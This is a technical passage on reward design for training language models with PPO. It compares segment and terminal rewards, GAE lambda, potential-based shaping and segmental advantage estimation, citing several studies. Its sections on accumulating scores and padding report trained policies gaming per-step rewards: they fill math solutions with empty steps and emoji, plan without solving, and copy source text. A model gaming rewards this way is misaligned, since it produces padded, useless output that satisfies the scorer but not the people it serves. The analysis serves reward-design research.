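Segment rewards can also make the starting point worse. Suppose every response makes a mistake that scores −1 and later corrects it for +1. The total is always 0, so a value model that predicts 0 is exact for the terminal reward. With segment rewards, the correct value after the mistake is 1, because the correction is still to come. If the value model predicts 0 there, PPO with a small $\lambda$ will penalise the mistake, even though it does not affect the total. Segment rewards are therefore most useful when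 later text does not reliably offset earlier scores.

### Advantages for the three sentences

In the coin-flip example, a value model that predicts zero everywhere is exact for segment rewards but wrong for the terminal reward. The advantages at $\lambda=0.95$ are as follows.

| Token | True advantage | Segment rewards, value model predicts zero | Terminal reward, value model predicts zero |
|---|---|---|---|
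| 1 | 0 | 0.291 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.770 | 0.129 |
| 21 | 0 | −0.242 | 0.135 |
| 40 | −1 | −0.642 | 0.358 |
| 41 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A terminal reward with an exact value model would give the same figures as segment rewards.

The first token's 0.291 is the sum of three discounted scores, $0.95^{19}-0.95^{39}+0.95^{59}$, or 0.377 − 0.135 + 0.048. This value, the −0.242 at token 21 and the 0.377 at token 41 are all noise, because these tokens had no effect on any score. Over many responses the coin flips cancel, so the average at each of these tokens is zero. Token 20 did decide a score, and its 0.770 is a true advantage of 1 plus −0.230 of noise from the two later sentences.

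The terminal reward gives token 20 only 0.129. More samples would not correct this, since 0.129 is also the average over all responses with a good first sentence. Token 40 receives +0.358 even though it made its sentence bad, because the response as a whole scored +1. On average, a token that makes the second sentence bad receives −0.358, which has the right sign but only about a third of the right magnitude.

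Setting $\lambda=1$ removes this bias, but a terminal reward then adds noise from earlier sentences. Token 60 should receive only the third sentence's score, but if the value model predicts zero, it receives the total of all three, and the first two add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. In a response of ten sentences, the noise at the last token would have a standard deviation of 3. Segment rewards remove this noise without relying on the value model, because a token's return does not include scores given before that token.

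The value model also needs several rounds to learn a terminal reward when its targets are bootstrapped, whereas in this example it is correct from the start with segment rewards.

*RUDDER* (2018), a general method for delayed rewards, makes the stronger claim that the number of TD updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay. But if the value model fits its targets perfectly in each round, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the delay. *RUDDER* redistributes a delayed reward so that the expected future reward is as close to zero as possible at every point. When that expectation is exactly zero, as in the coin-flip example, estimating an action's value only requires averaging its immediate rewards.

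### Reward delay and lambda

In the previous example, the decisive choice came at the end of a sentence, so the score followed immediately. Suppose instead that token 1 decides the first sentence's score, while the other two sentences remain coin flips. The value model predicts zero everywhere, so its predictions don't change with the choice. The table shows how much of the true advantage reaches token 1 on average, and the standard deviation of the noise from the other two sentences.

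| $\lambda$ | Segment rewards: credit | Segment rewards: noise | Terminal reward: credit | Terminal reward: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

With a terminal reward, all three scores arrive together at token 60, so lowering $\lambda$ shrinks the credit and the noise by the same factor. The ratio of credit to noise stays at 0.71, and the only effect is that the first token counts for less than later ones. With segment rewards, the first sentence's score is closer to the first token than the other two are, so lowering $\lambda$ reduces the noise much more than the credit, and the ratio is 2.6 at $\lambda=0.95$.

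Schulman and colleagues describe this with a response function, which gives the effect of an action on the expected reward $l$ steps later:

$$\chi(l;s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t].$$

At $\gamma=1$, the advantage is the sum of $\chi$ over all $l$. A perfect value model concentrates the whole effect of a choice at $l=0$. Segment rewards also bring the effect closer to the choice, but only as far as the end of the segment. If the value model contributes little, $\lambda$ must be large enough for GAE's reach of about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens to cover the distance between a choice and the rewards it affects.

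That distance can be longer than a segment. A wrong assumption in the first sentence may also lower the scores of the next two. If token 1 decides all three scores, its true advantage is 3 or −3, but at $\lambda=0.95$ the token receives only 19% of that advantage. Splitting the reward more finely would not help much with the later sentences' scores.

Wu and colleagues chose a smaller $\lambda$ for segment rewards, 0.95 instead of 0.99, which fits this account. But they tried only 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, so both chosen values are at the edges of the range and better ones may lie outside it.

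### Discounting, rescaling and the value target

The two versions are not equivalent when $\gamma<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a score of 1 on token 20 is worth 0.83 at the first token, and the same score on token 60 is worth 0.55. The objective therefore gives more weight to sentences early in the response. Wu and colleagues include $\gamma$ in their formulas, but their training details don't give its value.

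Their formula for the value target is also puzzling:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t)=\sum_{u=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{u-t}r_u+\gamma^{T-t}V_{\text{old}}(s_T).$$

The sum ends one token early and uses the old prediction $V_{\text{old}}(s_T)$ in place of the last token's reward. Taken literally, this would remove the only score from ordinary RLHF, so the value model could never learn it. With segment rewards, it would remove the completeness score and the last sentence's scores. This is probably a notation error, not how the training worked. Jiacheng Liu, whom Wu and colleagues thank for sharing PPO code, includes the last reward in his note *ppo norm* (2023) and trains the value model on the full observed return. verl, an open training library, instead trains it on the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. The paper's formula does not show which target the experiments used. The two targets differ greatly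 for a terminal reward at $\lambda=0.95$, but less with segment rewards because the next reward is closer.

Rescaling rewards can also break the equivalence. *ppo norm* describes reward whitening, an optional step in Hugging Face's TRL library that gives the token rewards in a batch a standard deviation of 1 and keeps their mean. If the mean is $m$ and the standard deviation is $s$, each reward becomes

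$$r_t'=\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m.$$

A token with no reward then receives $m-m/s$, which is negative when $m$ is positive and $s$ is below 1. In the example where each sentence scores +1 with probability 0.75, $s$ is about 0.27 for a terminal reward and 0.22 for segment rewards. In the original units, whitening subtracts 0.018 per token in the terminal version and 0.019 in the segment version. Over 60 tokens, the penalty is more than 1 in both versions, compared with an average score of 1.5. Whitening therefore penalises length in both versions, and their totals are no longer equal.

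### Scores that depend on later text

The equivalence also fails if a segment's score depends on text that comes after it, as with attention-weighted rewards. Suppose the policy has written a correct first sentence and then chooses between a second sentence that adds a new fact and one that contradicts the first. A scorer that reads the whole response gives the following scores.

| Second sentence | Score of first sentence | Score of second sentence | Total |
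|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Contradiction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the policy chooses each option half the time, the true advantages are +1 and −1. But the first sentence's score arrives at token 20, before the policy makes the choice. The return from the second sentence onwards is +1 in both cases, so PPO gives both options an advantage of zero. The tokens of the first sentence receive +1 or −1 for a choice the policy had not yet made. Neither a perfect value model nor a larger $\lambda$ solves this.

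Schulman and colleagues give a condition that explains why. Subtracting a quantity from an action's return does not bias the gradient if the quantity depends only on what came before the action. Leaving earlier segment rewards out of a token's return subtracts them from the total. This would not bias the gradient if those rewards were fixed before the token was chosen, but here they depend on the token.

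The relevance and factuality models used by Wu and colleagues take the whole answer as input before scoring its parts, so the score for one part can depend on the rest. This effect is probably small for factual errors, since a sentence's accuracy depends mostly on the sentence and the source passages. It may be larger for repetition, where either of two similar sentences could receive the low score.

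The position-based normalisation that Yin and colleagues use can cause the same problem, even if the raw scores depend only on earlier text, because a segment's relative position in the finished response depends on how much the policy writes after it. Suppose a typical score is 0.3 a quarter of the way through and 1 at the end. Their formula then puts it at 0.65 halfway through. If a response grows from ten segments to twenty, its fifth segment moves from the halfway point to the quarter point, and its score rises by 0.35 before division by the standard deviation. The tokens that made the response longer receive no credit for this rise.

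One solution is to score each segment without showing the scorer any later text, but the scorer then cannot detect later contradictions. Alternatively, the program can rescore all the sentences so far at each boundary and use the change in their total score as the reward. In the example, the first sentence gets +1. The second gets +1 if it adds a new fact, which raises the total from 1 to 2, or −1 if it adds a contradiction, which lowers the total from 1 to 0. The second sentence's tokens then have the correct advantages, and the rewards still add up to the score of the finished response. This method runs the scorer once per boundary instead of once per response.

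### Rewards on the wrong token

Placing a reward one token too early does more damage than placing it one token too late. In the coin-flip example, the last token of each sentence decides its score. If the score is placed at token 19 instead of token 20, the return from token 20 no longer includes it, so token 20 gets no credit for the score at any $\lambda$. This is another case where a score depends on text that comes after it.

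If the score arrives at token 21, token 20 receives 95% of it when $\lambda=0.95$ and the value model predicts zero. Token 21 also receives credit for a sentence that was already finished, but this noise averages out. An exact value model would remove the noise by predicting the score just before it arrives. In real text, the words before the full stop usually decide a sentence's quality, so placing the score one token early or late may matter little.

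The mistake is easy to make because the scorer and the policy may split the same text into different tokens. Wu and colleagues find sentence boundaries with a separate text-processing program, and their relevance and factuality models output each score at a marker placed before the segment. The training code then has to move each score to the policy's last token in that segment. If the score stayed at the marker, no token in the segment would get credit for it.

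### Several reward models and one value model

Wu and colleagues use a single value model for their relevance, factuality and completeness scores. This works in principle because the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values. After a comma, the model's value estimate should exclude the relevance score just given, but still include the factuality score of the unfinished sentence and the completeness score of the answer.

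However, the three scores arrive after very different delays, and PPO applies the same $\lambda$ to all of them. The table shows how much of each score directly reaches the first token it covers, assuming that part of a sentence is 10 tokens long, a sentence is 20 and the answer is 100.

| Score | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 63% | 91% |
| Factuality | 38% | 83% |
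| Completeness | 0.6% | 37% |

At their setting of 0.95, early tokens can get credit for completeness only through the value model's predictions. Raters still found the answers more complete than those from ordinary RLHF. Perhaps the value model learned to predict part of the completeness score, or the credit that reached the last few dozen tokens was enough.

A value model with a separate output for each score would allow a different $\lambda$ for each. The program would compute GAE for relevance, factuality and completeness separately and add the results using the reward weights:

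$$\hat A_t=\sum_k w_k\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda_k^{\,l}\,\delta_{t+l}^{(k)}.$$

If every $\lambda_k$ is the same, this equals ordinary GAE on the combined reward, provided that the value predictions are combined with the same weights as the rewards. The $\lambda_k$ could also differ, for example 0.99 for completeness and 0.95 for relevance and factuality. The drift penalty would also need its own output and $\lambda$, since it arrives at every token.

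## Whether segment rewards change what is being optimised

So far the terminal reward has equalled the sum of the segment scores, so giving the scores early changed only their timing. Many scoring rules have no terminal reward that the segment scores must add up to. They reward each good sentence or step, so a policy can raise its total by writing more of them.

### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each move from state $s$ to $s'$. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell show that such rewards leave a task's best policy unchanged for any potential $\Phi$.

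For $\gamma=1$ the proof is short. Let $s_1$ be the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ the finished response. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. This term depends on the prompt and not on what the policy writes, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount. The drift penalty doesn't change, so the best policy under the penalised objective stays the same.

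The condition on finished responses is easy to overlook. Suppose a program keeps the usual final score $R$ and also rewards each change in a reward model's output, which starts at 0 and ends at $R$. These changes sum to $R$, so the total reward is $2R$. Doubling the reward would not change the best policy if there were no drift penalty, but with one it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. To avoid this, the program would have to subtract $R$ at the last token.

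Conversely, the theorem shows that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces several failures of reward shaping to such rewards. In one, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. If the reward had been based on a potential, the gains and losses over a full circle would have cancelled out.

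Text generation is simpler than cycling because it never returns to an earlier state. If each segment's score depends only on the text so far, segment rewards give the same objective as a single final reward equal to the sum of the scores. The only question is then whether that sum is the right thing to maximise.

The toxicity rewards that Wu and colleagues use pass this test, because they add up to a constant minus the final toxicity. Extra sentences increase the total reward only if they lower the classifier's toxicity score for the whole text. A policy could exploit this by diluting a toxic sentence with harmless ones, but it could do the same with a single reward at the end.

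### Scores that accumulate

The question-answering rewards behave differently. Each clause earns +0.3 or −0.3 for relevance and each sentence +0.5 or −0.5 for factuality, and nothing cancels. After training, the reward models passed 81.6% of sentences as factual and 51.3% of clauses as relevant. For a sentence with one clause, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,(2\times0.816-1)+0.3\,(2\times0.513-1)\approx 0.316+0.008\approx 0.32.$$

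An extra sentence like this gives a net gain unless its drift penalty exceeds 0.32. At $\beta=0.3$, the penalty reaches that level when the sentence's total log-ratio is about 1.1, or 0.05 per token for a 20-token sentence. Almost all of the reward comes from factuality.

Answers might therefore grow until they reach the length limit. Wu and colleagues measured whether this happened on their development set, including when they removed one reward model at a time.

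| Rewards in training | Relevance pass rate | Factuality pass rate | Completeness score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

With all three rewards, answers grew by only 5%. Without the completeness reward, they became slightly shorter, although a one-clause sentence at those pass rates would still earn about 0.34. The average sentence's reward is evidently a poor predictor of length. Length depends on the sentence the policy would add next, which is more likely to be irrelevant once the answer has covered the question.

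With a relevance weight of 0.3, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for each clause, so it gains 0.2 with one clause and loses 0.1 with two. The relevance reward therefore limits length mainly because it is given per clause, while the factuality reward is given per sentence. With a weight of 0.2, the two-clause sentence would still gain 0.1. As expected, average length on the test set fell as the weight rose, from 109.6 tokens at 0.2 to 98.7 at 0.3 and 74.9 at 0.4.

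Without the relevance reward, every true sentence receives 0.5 whether or not it helps answer the question. Wu and colleagues found that the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages, which is an easy way to write true sentences. Answers averaged 179.3 tokens against a limit of 200, which suggests that many reached the limit and would otherwise have been longer. The accumulation of per-sentence rewards may not be the only cause, because copying also raises the completeness score, which is given once at the end. A run with only the factuality reward would help separate the two causes.

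A longer answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Someone who wants as many relevant facts as possible may be happy with an objective that rewards each one. But that objective differs from writing the answer people prefer, and the difference depends on the zero point of the scores. Adding a constant $c$ to a terminal reward does not change how answers rank, whereas adding $c$ to each of $n$ segment scores adds $cn$ to the total. If the factuality model had output 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, a false sentence would have received no penalty.

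### Trained on an average, used as a sum

The zero point is a particular problem for the reward model that Yin and colleagues train on whole-response preferences. Its training loss compares the average segment scores of two responses, and adding a constant to every segment score shifts both averages equally. The preference data therefore don't determine where zero should be, but its position strongly affects the policy, which maximises the sum of the segment scores.

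Suppose response A has two segments that score 1 each, and response B has six that score 0.5 each.

| | Average | Sum | Sum after subtracting 0.6 from each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.6 |

The reward model ranks A above B, but training a policy on the raw scores would favour B. Subtracting 0.6 from each score would make training favour A. Normalisation has a similar effect because it subtracts the typical score, so an extra segment increases the total reward only if it scores above typical.

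A segment's typical score depends on its position in the response. Yin and colleagues observe that responses often open with greeting-like phrases, which receive low scores. Subtracting one overall mean gives these phrases negative rewards, and the policy learns to leave them out. Segments in higher-scoring parts of the response still have positive rewards on average, so the policy can increase its total reward by adding more of them. Normalising by position is meant to avoid both problems. It produced AlpacaEval responses averaging 2,257 characters, compared with 2,420 when using an overall mean and standard deviation and 2,446 without normalisation.

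A fourth version normalised every segment by the statistics of final segments. If final segments tend to score above average, this should have given most segments negative rewards and shortened the responses. But it produced the longest responses, at 2,551 characters, so the zero point does not fully explain response length.

Even the position-based version does not fully turn the sum back into an average. Yin and colleagues estimate the mean scores once, from 60,000 examples in the preference data. As the policy improves, its segments should score above these fixed means, so each extra segment would again increase the total reward. Re-estimating the means on the policy's own responses would counteract this, but the objective would then change during training.

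Yin and colleagues' experiments on spreading a segment's score over its tokens sometimes change only the timing of the reward and sometimes change the objective too. Putting the whole score on the last token gives the same total as splitting it evenly over the tokens, but repeating the full score on every token counts a 20-token segment's score 20 times. They report that long responses usually contained some very negative segment scores. Repetition amplified these, which fits the short responses it produced. When only the last token of each segment was rewarded, responses became too long, and they suggest that the zeros between rewards diluted the negative scores. But zeros do not change the total, so the extra length must come from how PPO estimated the advantages, not from the objective.

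### Padding with empty steps

The clearest example of a policy exploiting a sum of rewards comes from mathematics. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. The policy earned 5 for a correct final answer and up to 1 for each step, scored by another model that estimates whether the solution is still on track.

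The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later single words and an emoji. Its total return was 146. Since a step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps. The step model rated the late steps poorly, at 0.12 to 0.20, but they still increased the return because scores were never negative.

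The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics with greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token each time, and with sampling. Before training, the model scored 24.90% with greedy decoding and 16.79% with sampling.

| Added to the reward for a correct answer | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| One learned score for the whole solution | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
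| Normalised step scores, early in training | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Clipped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Differences between step scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Clipped differences | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Normalisation delayed the collapse without preventing it, perhaps because a filler step that scores above the mean still receives a positive reward. However, the *Math-Shepherd* experiments also trained with PPO on step scores, using the same kind of labels, and accuracy improved. Those runs had no separate reward for a correct answer and used different policies, so it is hard to say why they did not collapse.

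### Clipping, differences and the minimum

Neither a fixed penalty for each step nor dividing the total reward by the number of steps reliably prevents padding. The penalty fails whenever a filler step scores more than the penalty. Dividing by the number of steps can fail because repeating the best step raises the average. If three steps score 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.73, and writing the last step ten times raises it to 0.93. Gao and colleagues tested both remedies on correct solutions padded with repeated text, and each could give the padded version a higher return than the original.

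Their first method, clipping, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With $\eta=0.8$, for example, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.68. Padding can no longer raise the total reward, but extra steps can lower it, so training can favour policies that merge or skip steps. The reward for a correct answer has to counteract this.

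Their second method rewards differences between neighbouring steps. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k=p_k-p_{k+1}\ (k<K-1),\qquad r_{K-1}=p_{K-1},\qquad r_K=0.$$

These rewards telescope, so their total is $p_1$, the first step's score, however long the solution is. They resemble potential-based shaping, except that each reward subtracts the score of a step the policy has not yet written. When PPO evaluates step $k$, it counts only the rewards from that step onwards, which leaves out the earlier reward that subtracted $p_k$. The return from step $k$ is therefore $p_k$ plus the reward for a correct answer, so PPO trains the policy to make each step score well on its own.

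That explains why the method still provides useful feedback about individual steps, but it also leaves the policy some incentive to add filler. If the policy writes its last step now, it receives only the reward for a correct answer. If it first writes a filler step that scores 0.9, its return is 0.9 higher, as long as the answer is just as likely to be correct. The same comparison applies at the next step, so PPO still reinforces delaying the end, even though the total is bounded.

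Clipping the scores before taking differences removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never positive. This may partly explain why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, though it beat differences alone by less than one point. It scored about one point higher on either measure than the reward for a correct answer alone. Gao and colleagues found improvements on nearly all measures across six models, so the modified step scores do seem to help, though the gain is much smaller than the harm done by the unmodified scores.

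Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum instead of the sum. They argue that one wrong step ruins a solution, and that the range of a sum grows with the number of steps while the range of a minimum does not. For every step up to and including the worst one, the return is the lowest score in the solution. For later steps, it is zero. Here is an example with three steps.

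| Step score | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

To get this from ordinary PPO code, they multiply each score by a weight that favours low scores:

$$r_k^*=\frac{e^{-r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\,r_k.$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst score survives, and adding up the transformed rewards gives the minimum.

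In one training example from Cheng and colleagues, a solution began with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and then went wrong. All nine scores summed to 2.54, but stopping after the planning would have earned 2.71. Policies trained on the sum learned to plan without solving anything. Using the minimum score instead does not directly fix this, since stopping after the planning would have earned 0.75, while the full solution earned −0.70. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so this objective favours short solutions, and the failures they list include responses with one step or none. They adjusted the baseline in their advantage estimator to address this.

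They report that training on the sum of rewards collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum reached the same performance as training on checked answers in about 30% as many steps. Their best model, which also used checked answers for a tenth of the data, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests. These runs used a PPO-style loss with a baseline computed from several responses instead of a value model, so they do not show how well a value model would learn to predict a minimum.

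The weights also depend on the whole solution, so the worst step so far loses its penalty if a later step is worse. Rewarding each step by the change in the lowest score so far could avoid this, because that change depends only on the text already written. In the table's example, the rewards would be 0.9, −1.7 and 0, which add up to the same minimum of −0.8.

The minimum suits proofs and calculations better than ordinary prose, because an essay with one weak sentence would score the same as one in which every sentence was just as weak.

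### Summed rewards and $\beta$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is now the total of the segment scores. If ten segments each improve by 0.1, the total rises by 1. At $\beta=0.1$, this multiplies the response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Raising a single final score by 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7.

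A single score has to offset the drift of the entire response, so the penalty discourages long responses more than short ones. Segment scores add a reward with each new segment, which can offset that segment's drift. This makes the penalty more even across lengths, but the penalty then cannot stop a policy from adding segments whose reward outweighs their drift penalty. In the padding example, 141 points of step reward could offset a total log-ratio of 1,410 at the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues used.

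The change in scale also makes the strongest evidence for segment rewards harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues found that their method did better than giving the average segment score once at the end, and they list the same default $\beta$ of 0.01 for their PPO runs. Suppose both versions normalise their scores to a standard deviation of 1 and a response has 20 segments. The total then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 if the segment scores are independent, and 20 if they are perfectly correlated. Relative to the reward, the penalty would be 4.5 to 20 times weaker in the segment version, so some of the improvement could come from letting the policy drift further from the reference model. But 0.01 may be too small to restrain either version much. Comparing the two at equal divergence from the reference model, instead of equal $\beta$, would settle this.

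### Discounting

When $\gamma<1$, the theorem still holds for $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, but with the plain difference $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Suppose two responses to the same prompt each have three 16-token sentences, and the toxicity after each sentence is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 in the first response and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 in the second. With the plain difference, both have a return of −0.5 at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the returns from the first token are −0.39 and −0.34, so the policy gets a higher return by leaving its toxic sentence until the end.

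Discounting limits the return from accumulating rewards. If every 20-token sentence earns 0.32, an endless response has a return of about 1.45 at $\gamma=0.99$. The policy still has an incentive to pad, because whenever it could stop, one more sentence is worth about 0.26.

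## Estimating advantages by segment instead of by token

The choice of where to give rewards is separate from the choice of where to use the value model when estimating advantages. Wu, Hu and colleagues rewarded every sentence but used ordinary GAE, which bootstraps at every token. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, keep a single reward for the final answer and bootstrap only at segment boundaries.

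### Segmental advantage estimation

Gong and colleagues argue that most tokens carry little information, so predicting a value after each one adds more error than signal. Their method starts a new segment at every token the policy gave a probability below a threshold (0.2 in the main experiments). They reason that the policy can easily predict the rest of a phrase or calculation, while a surprising token often marks a new step.

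Ordinary GAE averages the $n$-step estimates $\hat A_t^{(n)}$ for every $n$. The segmental version keeps only those that stop at a boundary. If tokens $b_1,\dots,b_m$ start the segments after token $t$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(b_k-t)}+\lambda^m\big(G_t-V(s_t)\big).$$

The TD error at a later token $u$ appears in every estimate that stops after $u$. If $c$ boundaries lie between $t$ and $u$, the weights of those estimates add up to

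$$(1-\lambda)(\lambda^c+\cdots+\lambda^{m-1})+\lambda^m=\lambda^c.$$

Each TD error therefore shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ per boundary instead of per token, which gives the recursion

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda_t\hat A_{t+1},\qquad \lambda_t=\begin{cases}\lambda&\text{if token }t+1\text{ starts a segment,}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method differs from ordinary GAE only in $\lambda_t$, so it adds almost no computation. Every token still has its own advantage. Within a segment, the advantages of two tokens differ by the change in the value model's prediction between them, as they do at $\lambda=1$.

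In a 10,000-token response at $\lambda=0.95$, ordinary GAE gives the final reward a weight of about $10^{-223}$ at the first token. Estimating advantages by segment raises this weight to about $10^{-11}$ with 20-token segments and 0.08 with 200-token segments. The method still depends on the value model unless segments are long or $\lambda$ is very close to 1.

Placing boundaries at improbable tokens biases the advantage estimates, because whether there is a boundary depends on which token the policy samples. In the Canberra example, with a threshold of 0.5, "It" (probability 0.4) starts a segment but "Sydney" (0.6) does not. In the advantages of earlier tokens, $\lambda$ therefore shrinks the TD error of "It" but not that of "Sydney". The full stop before this token should have an advantage of zero, but even with an exact value model its average estimate is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.95 × 1.2 =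 0.024 at $\lambda=0.95$, and 0.48 at $\lambda=0$. Boundaries that depend only on the text so far, such as the ends of sentences, avoid this bias.

### Results on mathematics

Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with eight responses per prompt, a pretrained value model and no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Segmental | PPO, length-dependent $\lambda$ | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | GRPO |
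|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.54 | 35.42 | 34.79 | 35.42 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 25.42 | 29.17 | 27.50 |
| AMC | 77.56 | 78.39 | 74.85 | 74.10 |
| BeyondAIME | 17.62 | 16.33 | 16.25 | 15.31 |
| Average | 40.98 | 38.89 | 38.76 | 38.08 |

The GRPO scores come from step 400, because that run deteriorated afterwards, and the other scores come from step 600. The length-dependent version takes only the rule for $\lambda$ from VAPO, and uses $\alpha=0.2$ instead of VAPO's 0.05. A two-point lead, reported without ranges across runs, is modest evidence, but the segmental method also beat GRPO and $\lambda=1$ with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters, and on programming and science questions. Gong and colleagues do not state which $\lambda$ they used across boundaries, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

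It is unclear how much the choice of boundaries matters. With the 4-billion-parameter model, splitting segments at improbable tokens beat the baselines for all thresholds from 0.05 to 0.9. Fixed segments of 200 tokens and segments split at line breaks did worse. According to the paper's appendix, both still led to faster learning than PPO at $\lambda=1$, but according to its conclusion, uniform segments did not improve sample efficiency.

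Gong and colleagues also tested the advantages directly. They sampled 32 continuations from the start and the end of a segment, took the difference in success rate, and assigned it to every token in between. Their estimator correlated with this reference better than ordinary GAE did at any $\lambda$ they tried. But the reference gives every token in a segment the same value. If one token in each 20-token segment raised or lowered the chance of success by 0.5 and the other 19 had no effect, the exact token advantages would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the reference. The test therefore supports the claim that the method tracks which segments helped, but it does not show whether the method finds the right tokens inside them.

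### What the bias bound covers

Gong and colleagues derive a limit on the bias of the first token's advantage. They assume segments of equal length $M$ and a value model whose error at token $t$ is at most $Ce^{(T-t)/\beta}$, so that it can be larger further from the end. Here $\beta$ is a length scale in tokens, not the KL coefficient. The bound is

$$|\text{bias}|\le Ce^{T/\beta}\Big[1+\frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\Big].$$

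The 1 in the brackets comes from the error in the prediction before the first token, which does not bias the gradient. The fraction comes from errors at later boundaries, which can bias it. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $\beta=1000$, the fraction is 0.98 for one-token segments, 0.71 for 20-token segments and 0.18 for 200-token segments. Leaving out the 1 makes the method look better, because the bound then falls by 81% between one-token and 200-token segments instead of by 40%.

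However, the fraction is also zero at $\lambda=1$ for any segment length, so minimising bias alone would mean not bootstrapping at all. The segmental method still scored higher than PPO with $\lambda=1$, presumably because its estimates have lower variance, which the bound does not cover. The proof also assumes fixed segment boundaries, whereas the experiments placed them at improbable tokens, so the proof does not account for the side effect described above.

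### Segmental estimates with segment rewards

The same recursion works when rewards arrive at every sentence. In the earlier example, three 20-token sentences have coin-flip scores of +1, −1 and +1, and the value model predicts zero everywhere. We now put a boundary after each sentence and set $\lambda=0.95$.

| Token | True advantage | Ordinary GAE | Segmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.291 | 0.953 |
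| 20 | 1 | 0.770 | 0.953 |
| 21 | 0 | −0.242 | −0.050 |
| 40 | −1 | −0.642 | −0.050 |
| 41 | 0 | 0.377 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sentence's own reward now reaches its first token with weight 1 instead of 0.377. The next sentence's reward also reaches that token with weight 0.95 instead of 0.135, so the good third sentence almost cancels the penalty for the bad second one. This extra noise takes more samples to average out.

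The larger weight on later sentences hurts when their scores don't depend on the current sentence. It helps when an early choice affects those scores and the value model's estimates don't reflect that effect. For the case where token 1 determines only the first sentence's score, the table gives the credit that reaches token 1 and the standard deviation of the noise from the other two sentences. For the case where token 1 determines all three scores, the table gives the share of its true advantage that token 1 receives.

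| Estimator | Credit | Noise | Credit ÷ noise | Share if it decides all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAE, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.6 | 19% |
| Ordinary GAE, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Segmental, $\lambda=0.95$ | 1 | 1.31 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Segmental, $\lambda=0.36$ | 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Segmental, $\lambda=0$ | 1 | 0 | no noise | 33% |

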